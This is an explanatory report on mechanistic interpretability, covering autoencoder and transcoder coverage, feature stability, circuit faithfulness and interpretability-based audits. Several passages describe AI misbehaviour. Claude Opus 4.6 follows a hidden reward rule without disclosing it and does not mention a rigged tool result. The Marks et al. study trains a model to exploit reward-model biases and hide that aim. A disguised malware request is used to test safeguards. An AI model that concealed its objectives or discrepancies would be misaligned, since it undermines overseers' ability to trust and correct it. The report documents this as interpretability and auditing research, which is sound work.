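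In one case, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model read the problem.

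Another test changed a description to see whether the model's behaviour changed with it. The user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a rule that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers edited a description so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. This is better evidence than an earlier test, in which they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description of a planned rhyme. That edit worked about half the time and might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, whereas the reward edit didn't name a number for the model to repeat. However,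 the reward prompt was artificial, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the model's behaviour on it is brittle.

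## How much of a model do the findings cover?

Researchers have measured the share of prompts they could explain, of outputs their features reproduce, of activity those features account for, and of concepts they have found. These figures come from different models and are shares of different totals, so nobody can add or multiply them to get the share of a whole model that is explained. If an autoencoder accounts for 65% of the variation in one layer's activity, for example, it doesn't follow that researchers can explain 65% of the model's answers.

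### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. This is an informal estimate, based on their own judgment of what counted as insight. They also chose the prompts, so the estimate may not hold for what people usually ask Claude.

The published cases come from that successful quarter. The researchers call them existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in a certain context but not how common it is. They also call them a biased sample, shaped by the limits of their tools. A method that works best when a few clear features drive the answer tends to produce tidy explanations, so the published cases may make the model look more orderly than it is. The many failures also make a search that finds nothing less conclusive. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no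 problem in a model would be only modest evidence that it is safe, because they could easily have missed one.

Even a successful case covers only a small fraction of the mechanisms the model uses on its prompt. The simplified diagrams also leave out features that the model needs but that seem uninteresting. Ameisen and colleagues calculated coverage scores for the fuller graphs behind these diagrams, but deliberately did not measure how much of an output the diagrams themselves account for.

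### Half of the next tokens

A harder test is to run the full replacement model, which has no error nodes to correct it. Ameisen and colleagues ran this test on an 18-layer research model, using a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 10 million features. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts.

The team took those prompts from random short passages in a public dataset, keeping only cases where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with a probability below 80%. One passage about projectors ends "depending on how images are", and the next word is "projected". The filter removed very easy predictions, which the replacement model would probably have matched more often, but also those that the original model got wrong. The rate on ordinary text could therefore be higher or lower than 50%. The test was lenient in one respect,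 because the replacement model still used the original model's attention layers.

The 50% figure comes from a model other than Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for Haiku had three times as many features as the CLT used for that figure, and more than twice as many were active on each token (235 against 88), but its reconstruction error was nearly twice as high (21.7% against 11.5%). There is therefore no reason to assume that a replacement model for Haiku would match the original as often.

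### How much of a graph ends in error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of an attribution graph depends on error nodes with two scores:

- **Replacement score.** This is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can follow all the way back to the prompt without reaching an error node.
- **Completeness score.** This gives partial credit. It takes the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens and averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes that influence the output more.

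For example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". With the CLT, the graph for this prompt had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

The replacement scores may differ so much because CLT graphs have shorter paths, which lose less influence to error nodes. If 20% of the input at every step comes from error nodes, a two-step path keeps $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of its influence, but a four-step path keeps only $0.8^4 = 41\%$. For the same reason, long chains of reasoning should be harder to trace than short ones, even if the transcoder is equally accurate at each step.

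These scores are for one prompt and for the graph before pruning. Across 260 test prompts, the switch from per-layer transcoders to CLTs brought the biggest improvement, while adding features gave large but diminishing gains. Pruning lowers the scores again, because the team counts every removed node as an error. The table shows this for a prompt that asks for an acronym:

| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness score |
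|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph small enough to read in one sitting is noticeably less complete than the one the software produces. The scores also treat the attention patterns as given, so a graph can score well without explaining why the model attended to the decisive word.

A local replacement model with a good score may still react to changes differently from the original model. The team altered the activations in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), but the normalised error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over the following layers. The largest CLTs reconstructed activations better than smaller ones but matched the direction of the effects slightly less well.

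### What a missing third does to the output

Researchers usually report a normalised reconstruction error, which is the fraction of variance left unexplained. For the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, this error was at most 35%. That isn't directly comparable with the 21.7% for Haiku's cross-layer transcoder (CLT), because the SAEs reconstruct the residual stream at one layer, whereas the CLT reconstructs what the MLPs add at every layer.

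A small error can still remove information that the model needs. With the reconstructions from the SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, as described earlier, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. By another common measure, the same SAE scored 98.2%:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

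$L_{\text{original}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with all the activations at that layer set to zero. In a hypothetical example where the normal loss is 2 and the loss with zeros is 12, an SAE that raises the loss to 2.18 scores 98.2%. But loss falls only slowly as developers add computing power, so a rise of 0.18 can leave the model no better than one trained with much less computing power.

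GPT-4's 98.2% is high because the comparison is weak. Setting the residual stream to zero deletes everything the model has computed up to that layer, and almost any reconstruction is better than that. The 79% that Bricken and colleagues reported for their one-layer model in 2023 came from a harder test. They compared their SAE with removing a single MLP layer, which leaves the rest of the stream in place. The higher score for GPT-4 is therefore not evidence of better coverage. Gao and colleagues themselves prefer the comparison with training compute.

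### Would larger autoencoders close the gap?

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to their normalised error:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \ln k \,-\, 0.017 \ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \ln n} \;+\; e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of features and $k$ is how many of them can be active at once. The first term shrinks as $n$ grows, but the second doesn't depend on $n$. With 16 million features and 128 active at once, the terms are about 0.05 and 0.18, for a total error of 23%. According to the formula, even an unlimited number of features would leave an error of 18%.

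The group extrapolated this floor from the sizes it tested. Allowing more active features lowers the floor, but in tests on GPT-2 small it also made the features harder to describe with simple word patterns. The group had not expected a floor and could only suggest that the activations contain noise or some other structure that SAEs can't capture.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error itself. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and collected about 247,000 activations. They then tested how well a matrix $B$, the same for every activation, could predict the error (the activation $x$ minus its reconstruction $\hat{x}$) from the activation itself:

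$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r$$

A linear map $B$ predicts part of an SAE's error from the activation $x$. The predicted part, $Bx$, is the linear error, and the remainder, $r$, is the nonlinear error. The linear part accounted for about half of the error, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% between SAEs. Random noise could not be predicted this way. A similar method predicted the size of the error even better. Large SAEs also mostly did poorly on the same tokens as small ones. Engels and colleagues infer that there are whole regions of the activation space that SAEs mostly fail to learn.

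As SAEs trained on the middle layers of the Gemma models grew, with the number of active features held roughly constant, the linear error shrank but the nonlinear error stayed about the same. The features that a larger SAE would find therefore seem to be in the linear part. When the researchers trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the nonlinear part reconstructed its target less accurately and its features were harder to interpret.

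The nonlinear error made the model's predictions worse in proportion to the error's size. Searching for the best combination of features for each activation reduced the error only slightly, while using information from SAEs at earlier layers reduced it more. These results suggest that larger SAEs will recover some of what is missing, but probably not all, if the trend in these fairly small models continues and also holds in commercial ones.

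SAE errors damage a model's predictions, but apparently no more than other realistic changes of the same size. Engels and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Gurnee in which the errors did more damage than random changes of the same size. Later studies found no such difference when they compared the errors with more realistic changes, based on the difference between two real activations.

### How many concepts are missing?

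Amodei wrote in a 2025 essay that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. That would put coverage at about 3%. Most of the features found were dead, and counting only the 12 million or so live ones lowers coverage to about 1%.

The total is a guess, and others have guessed very differently. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from evidence that the number of things a model can know grows with the square of the width of its residual stream. If Claude 3 Sonnet's stream has about 8,200 numbers per token, which is also a guess, this suggests roughly 67 million features. The share found then depends mostly on which guess is right:

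| Guess at the total | Counting all 34 million features | Counting the 12 million live ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion (Amodei) | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| 67 million (LessWrong post) | 51% | 18% |

Even with a reliable total for the model's concepts, dividing the number of live features by that total could overstate the share found, because SAEs often split one concept into several narrower features. The SAEs also covered only the middle layer, and the model may represent other concepts in other layers.

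Adding features also brings diminishing returns. In the SAE with 4 million features, 35% were dead, and in the one with 34 million, 65% were. The larger SAE had about eight times as many features in total but only between four and five times as many live ones.

SAEs tend to miss rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that the less often a concept occurs, the larger an SAE must be to have a feature for it. This helps explain how their SAEs could account for 65% of the variation in the activations while possibly containing only a small share of the model's concepts. Similarly, someone who knows a few thousand common English words can recognise most of the words on a typical page, even though those words are a tiny part of the dictionary. The gaps are likely to matter most for specialised knowledge and unusual requests.

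### What circuit tracing leaves out

Even a CLT that reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly would leave gaps, because the standard graphs take attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this made the graphs "essentially useless", and they chose case studies in which attention was not central. Later methods address this gap by tracing attention, but the 2025 case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku did not use them.

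Graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature can matter because something has switched it off. To explain why Claude invented an answer, for example, researchers have to explain why its "can't answer" features were not active enough to stop it. The researchers found those features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people and looking for features that were active on at least one of them. This works only if they already suspect which prompts to compare. There are tens of millions of inactive features, too many to show in a graph. The researchers suggest removing active features one at a time to see which inactive ones then switch on.

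Error nodes can hide nearly all of a model's computation on unusual text. The researchers asked Claude to write password-stealing malware, disguising the request with misspellings and odd capital letters. Claude refused, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. The CLT's training data probably included little text of this kind. People who try to get around a model's safeguards often write such text on purpose, so average coverage on ordinary documents may overstate how much an investigator would see in these cases.

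Long prompts are also harder to cover, because the number of possible connections between features grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length. With 235 active features per token, a ten-token prompt has about 2,350 active features and up to 2.8 million pairs that could be connected. A prompt of 100,000 tokens would have 23.5 million active features and up to 276 trillion pairs. The software can avoid computing the full graph by starting at the output and following only the most influential nodes. This keeps the graph manageable, but each graph then covers a smaller share of what the model computed. Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens in all their SAE experiments.

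Even a pruned graph can have tens of thousands of edges. Lindsey and colleagues say that an experienced researcher can often spot the main mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting follow-up tests. The labels can still be wrong. In the addition study, the team at first thought that one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it was a feature for adding 6 and 9. They caught such errors because they could check every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but no complete set of examples exists for a concept such as a harmful request.

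*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to do some of this work. In one prompt, the model gets a list of the 50 most influential features to sort into meaningful groups. The prompt rules out groups for grammar or sentence structure, so features with those roles stay ungrouped. Using the model saves time and makes the graph easier to read, but the reader still sees only a selection from the graph, as with diagrams people draw by hand.

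### Small models, short answers

The best-studied commercial models are old by the standards of late 2026. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024 and Claude 3.5 Haiku that October, and neither was the company's most capable model even then. Outside researchers depend on open models for which someone has trained transcoders. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) used Gemma-2-2B and a public cross-layer transcoder with about 2.5 million features, a twelfth as many as the Haiku transcoder. It kept the attention patterns fixed, and its example prompts again included the one about Dallas. Public transcoders now exist for models about ten times larger, but they are still far from covering the systems most people use.

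*Risk and Refusal* (2026) studies how chatbots respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. The models in its main experiments lacked either open weights or suitable transcoders, so the researchers made graphs for three open models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. One of these, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had no transcoders either, so they fed its responses to a related model, Qwen3-1.7B, and traced that model instead. They describe the graphs as showing which concepts recur, not what caused the responses.

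The responses in that study had up to 300 tokens, and the researchers combined the graphs for individual tokens into one graph per response. If someone instead spent one to two hours on the graph for each token, a 300-token response would take 300 to 600 hours. Many tokens need no explanation, but researchers would have to decide which ones do. The problem is far greater for agents, which can read files, run programs and write many thousands of tokens during one task.

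The natural language autoencoders described earlier, which Anthropic tested on models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6, accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations. This is similar to the figure for the 2024 SAEs, but it isn't the share of the activations that researchers correctly understand, because the written descriptions contain some false statements.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tries to make longer texts manageable with graphs of whole conversation turns. In one test, Claude wrote 12 paragraphs of instructions and eight questions that each depended on a different paragraph. For instance, "What is 347 multiplied by 28?" depended on an instruction to solve maths problems step by step. For every question, the right paragraph received a larger share of the attribution than it did for a neutral question, in all three architectures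 tested. The method can therefore identify the relevant part of a long prompt, but this prompt was artificial, with neatly separated instructions, and the test didn't establish how the model turned the relevant paragraph into an answer.

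## Are the extracted parts the ones the model really uses?

A set of features can reproduce a model's activations or outputs well and still misdescribe how the model produced them. Similarly, a pupil who gets 7 × 8 right may have memorised the times table or added 8 seven times, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

If features are a model's own working parts, researchers should find roughly the same ones regardless of the SAE's size or the random numbers its training starts from. They should also be able to tell these features apart from those of an untrained network. Studies from 2024 and 2025 found problems with all three expectations.

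### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, a feature from the smaller one often splits into several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues saw a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes text. This could be harmless, since the narrower features may describe the same thing accurately in more detail.

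Absorption is more serious because it makes labels unreliable. Suppose an SAE has a feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the SAE can include the "starts with L" direction in the "lion" feature and leave the general feature off. The reconstruction is just as good and uses one fewer active feature, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Someone reading the active features would wrongly conclude that the model had not registered the first letter of "lion". The texts that activate the general feature wouldn't reveal the gap, because they all contain words that start with L.

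*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured both effects in the Gemma Scope SAEs. It used probes trained to detect a word's first letter from only $k$ features. If a probe does much better with two features than with one, the SAE has split the information between them. This happened for the letter L but not for N. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher absorption rates, so making an SAE larger doesn't solve the problem.

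### Is there one right set of features?

The sparsity penalty can also make an SAE merge concepts that the model keeps separate. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE might have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The penalty favours the nine combinations, even if the model handles colour and shape independently.

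In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this, mainly in SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features trained on one layer of GPT-2 small. They first inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the smaller SAE had been missing that information, and if it got worse, the information was already there and was now included twice. Small SAEs miss some things altogether, since the SAE with 1,536 features had 657 with no close match in the one with 768, including a feature for the phrase "make sure".

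The group trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first to test whether the features of large SAEs are basic units. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions. It broke the direction for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini was then given descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five original features they came from. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

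The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. Related features also tend to point in similar directions, so the direction for Einstein might overlap with one for scientists even if the model represented Einstein as a single unit. The decomposition therefore doesn't prove that the model builds Einstein from those parts. But together with the missing features, it is good evidence against the hope that a large enough SAE will yield one complete list of basic features, although Leask and colleagues did not test SAEs as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet. They suggest choosing the SAE size that works best for each task.

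### The same data, different features

An SAE starts training with random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in these starting weights. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on activations from one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm then paired the features of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

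Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shared only 42% of their features. Across nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30%.

Pairs of SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features than pairs of TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small L1 SAEs for GPT-2 had found that over 90% of features were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger SAE size reduced it. The unshared features were harder to describe on average, though some had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the feature matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single training run can therefore miss features that people would find meaningful.

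Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, and a feature from one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others on average. Most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, so for a fair comparison the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. This still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable features did. The unstable features' labels also more often described surface details such as fragments of words.

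Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, but the SAEs seem to divide that region along different directions. This is expected for a concept such as the days of the week, which lies on a circle and has no natural pair of directions.

This reply supports the view that SAEs find real structure in the activations. It is less useful for researchers who want to use a particular unstable feature as a step in a circuit, since another training run would probably have produced a different feature. Its evidence also comes mainly from a small model with fairly small SAEs, where Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that runs should agree more.

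### Readable features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same mean and spread, which left the models unable to predict text. The researchers then trained SAEs on the models' activations, had a language model label 100 features from each SAE, and scored the labels mainly with the fuzzing test described earlier.

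For Pythia-6.9B, the random versions scored about as well as the trained model. When the researchers gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding as a control, the scores fell nearly to chance. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the trained version scored higher than the random ones. Bricken and colleagues had likewise found that such scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones.

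Features in a random network can be readable because the network still gives each word the same embedding every time. Later layers can scramble the embedding for "lion" and still leave a pattern that an SAE can detect, and a feature that is active only on "lion" is easy to label. Features from the random models did tend to respond to only one or a few tokens. Features became less tied to particular tokens in the later layers of the trained models, but not in those of the random ones.

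Heap and colleagues suggest that an SAE might be describing a random network correctly, because such a network still performs a simple computation, preserving the structure of its input. They don't conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. Testing predictions of how changing a feature affects the model's behaviour gives better evidence of learned computation than label scores do, since a random network has no useful behaviour to explain.

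### A circuit without its middle step

Circuits can also misdescribe a computation, but in a language model nobody knows the true circuit to compare them with. A small research team therefore built a network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where "a XOR b" means that exactly one of a and b is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer computes four values:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

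$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If a is true and b is false, then $e = 1+1-1 = 1$ and $f = 0$. If a and b are equal, both values are 0. So $e+f$ is 1 exactly when a XOR b is true, and $g+h$ does the same for c and d. The second layer combines them:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The result is 1 only if both conditions hold. The network therefore works in two steps, and the second depends entirely on the first.

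The team trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features were ever active. Four of its first-layer features each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, then wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. A simple feature of this kind would be:

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$$

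This is 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. An attribution graph based on such features would run straight from the inputs to the answer. But the real network could not produce a true answer if its second layer were stopped from reading $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. Using a separate transcoder for each layer also reproduced the network perfectly and kept the two steps.

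The CLT took the shortcut because of its sparsity penalty. For each active feature, the penalty depends on the length of the feature's decoder directions concatenated into one vector. If a feature writes to $N$ layers with a direction of length 1 for each, the concatenated length is $\sqrt{N}$, whereas $N$ separate features would have a total length of $N$. For two layers, that is about 1.4 against 2. Once a feature is strongly active, the tanh function in the penalty levels off, and writing to further layers adds almost nothing to the penalty. The CLT can therefore reduce its loss by moving more of the computation into early features, even if the model does that computation later.

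### Does this happen in language models?

The team found indirect evidence in two models. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way, the number was about equal across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the team measured how much each layer's features contributed to the most likely next token on dozens of prompts. With a public CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers, but with per-layer transcoders it was spread fairly evenly.

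The two tools also gave different explanations of how Gemma continues the MIT software licence, which contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The per-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, which worked together with features for forms of "sell". Suppressing the verb features made the model predict "selling" instead, and the same features worked on an invented licence. The CLT graph had no equivalent features and suggested that the model had memorised the text.

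One of several objections from readers was that a shortcut does little harm if it always gives the right answer, so the team should look for inputs on which the CLT and the network differ. Such inputs are easy to find for a simple version of the shortcut that adds up four features like $s$, one for each true case. If a and b are both 1, c is 2 and d is −1, the original network gives $g = 2$ and $i = 1$, while all four shortcut features are 0. The team replied that two circuits can agree on every input and still compute the answer differently, as two methods of multiplication do.

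Another reader thought the licence example might show only that this CLT had missed one feature. The team replied that the CLT's penalty makes it more likely to miss such features, but accepted that Gemma may have memorised the licence, in which case the per-layer transcoders show an intermediate step that Gemma doesn't use. A shortcut that lists every case is also far easier with 16 possible inputs than with ordinary text. The proposed remedy is to penalise each layer's decoder direction separately. One reader had tried something similar on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers, which casts some doubt on the explanation, or at least on the remedy.

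If the bias is common, a graph that shows an intermediate step is more trustworthy than one that shows a direct link. The Texas features in the Dallas example appeared despite the bias, and swapping them for California features changed the answer as expected. A graph that seems to show pure memorisation may be missing a step.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect method of checking circuits might leave more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute a XOR b. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits gave the right answers without the rest of the network.

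They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. More than one reading can fit, because XOR can be written as "a or b, but not both", as "a without b, or b without a", or as other formulas. Each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. They also tried the opposite approach, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for neurons that responded to interventions as the algorithms' steps should. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 different ways to match steps to neurons.

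The number of explanations grew with the size of the network, but fell as the researchers trained it on more tasks at once, up to about four. Language models do many tasks, so they may have fewer alternative explanations. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Some of the explanations counted may differ only slightly, and the circuit test didn't require researchers to show that the parts left out were irrelevant. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would require this.

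They also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If the goal is only to predict or control a model, any explanation that reliably allows this may be enough. But explanations that agree on the tested inputs can disagree on new ones, as in the XOR example, so their reliability on new inputs needs to be tested separately.

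Two circuits for the same task can also differ because the model handles some examples differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from different variants of one task could share few connections and work poorly on each other's examples. Its method groups examples that the model seems to process alike, then finds a circuit for each group.

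### Taking the weights apart

SAEs and transcoders imitate a model's activations with a new network, which leaves room for the imitation to work differently. Parameter decomposition instead splits up the model's own weights. It writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces, so that its output for an input $x$ is approximately:

$$Wx \approx \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$$

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each piece as reading one direction, $v_c$, and writing another, $u_c$. The number $g_c$ is 0 if the piece isn't needed for the current token. An earlier method required a full set of the model's matrices for every component, which took a lot of computing resources. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) required fewer resources because it used these simple pieces and grouped those that are active together.

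Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version to a complete but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method, which the company Goodfire published in April 2026, requires that unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination without changing the output. This prevents a common mistake, in which two pieces that cancel each other can look irrelevant because removing both has no effect, even though removing either one alone would change the output. During training, the method therefore tries random combinations and also searches for the most damaging ones.

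About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, and 205 of them were needed for a typical token. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different selections of these pieces. The last column shows what share of its training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces used | Prediction loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
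| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

The 12% is close to the 10% for the GPT-4 autoencoder described earlier, but the models are too different to compare directly, and the autoencoder replaced the activations at only one layer. The pieces also cover attention, and the researchers report less feature splitting than with transcoders. The method balanced sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders trained in the usual way, but this advantage disappeared when both had the same training objective.

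The decomposition still failed the hardest version of its own test, a search for damaging combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces. The model's predictions differed from the original's by a KL divergence, a standard measure, of 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but the result leaves open how faithful the pieces are to the original model. Some pieces also seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, the same problem that led researchers away from neurons.

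### Training models with fewer connections

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to take apart. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. The researchers trained the models on Python code and, for each of 20 simple tasks, removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance on that task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary "dense" model that predicted text equally well.

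One task was to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the detection signal to find the opening mark, then copies the single-or-double signal to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It still worked when the researchers fixed everything else in the model at its average value, and removing it severely damaged performance.

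Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made that mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure on new inputs is strong evidence for the circuit. The dense models' mistake also suggests that sparse and dense models may share some mechanisms.

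*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in a dense model.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Each of the three circuits they studied by hand took a researcher about a day, and they had chosen those circuits because they looked simple. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

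To learn about an existing dense model, the researchers trained a sparse one with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change back to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These preliminary results show that the two models' activations correspond well enough to steer the dense model through the sparse one, but they don't show that the dense model uses the same circuit. Gao and colleagues suggest using bridges to study narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, where a sparse model wouldn't have to match everything the dense one can do.

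## Has interpretability helped to find or fix problems in models?

Researchers can test interpretability methods on practical tasks, such as finding a hidden flaw or detecting a harmful request. They can score the results and compare them with those of simpler methods without settling what the extracted features really are. Such tests are useful because researchers have no list of the features a model really uses, so they can't check extracted features against one.

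### A hidden objective and four teams

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published an experiment of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's responses. If the reward model has biases, the chatbot can learn to exploit them instead of giving good answers. The researchers deliberately trained a language model to do this. They first trained it on invented documents about a study that had supposedly found 52 such biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is unsuitable. They then rewarded the model for acting on most of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them.

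The model also started to act on biases that this further training had left out. For example, it ended poems with a verse about the poem itself more often as training went on, although the researchers never rewarded such verses. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models as well as a set of separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

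An auditor could also get some of the evidence without looking inside the model. The model had learned to conceal its aim when it answered as the assistant, but in other roles it sometimes revealed something about the biases. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened in 1.2% of samples when the model wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it continued a text that described the assistant from outside. The teams' success is therefore good evidence that an audit can uncover a concealed aim, but weaker evidence that the audit needs interpretability.

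Anthropic later gave the same search to an AI agent. According to a summary of *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, the agent solved the game 13% of the time under standard settings. Another Anthropic agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models.

### The objective seen from inside

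Lindsey and colleagues examined the same model with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features. They trained the transcoder on the kind of text used before fine-tuning, including the invented documents but no conversations with the assistant. One feature responded almost exclusively to texts about the fictional study and its biases. Yet when they formatted 100 short questions and statements as a dialogue between a human and an assistant, the feature was active on all of them. Without that format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Poems are the subject of one of the biases.

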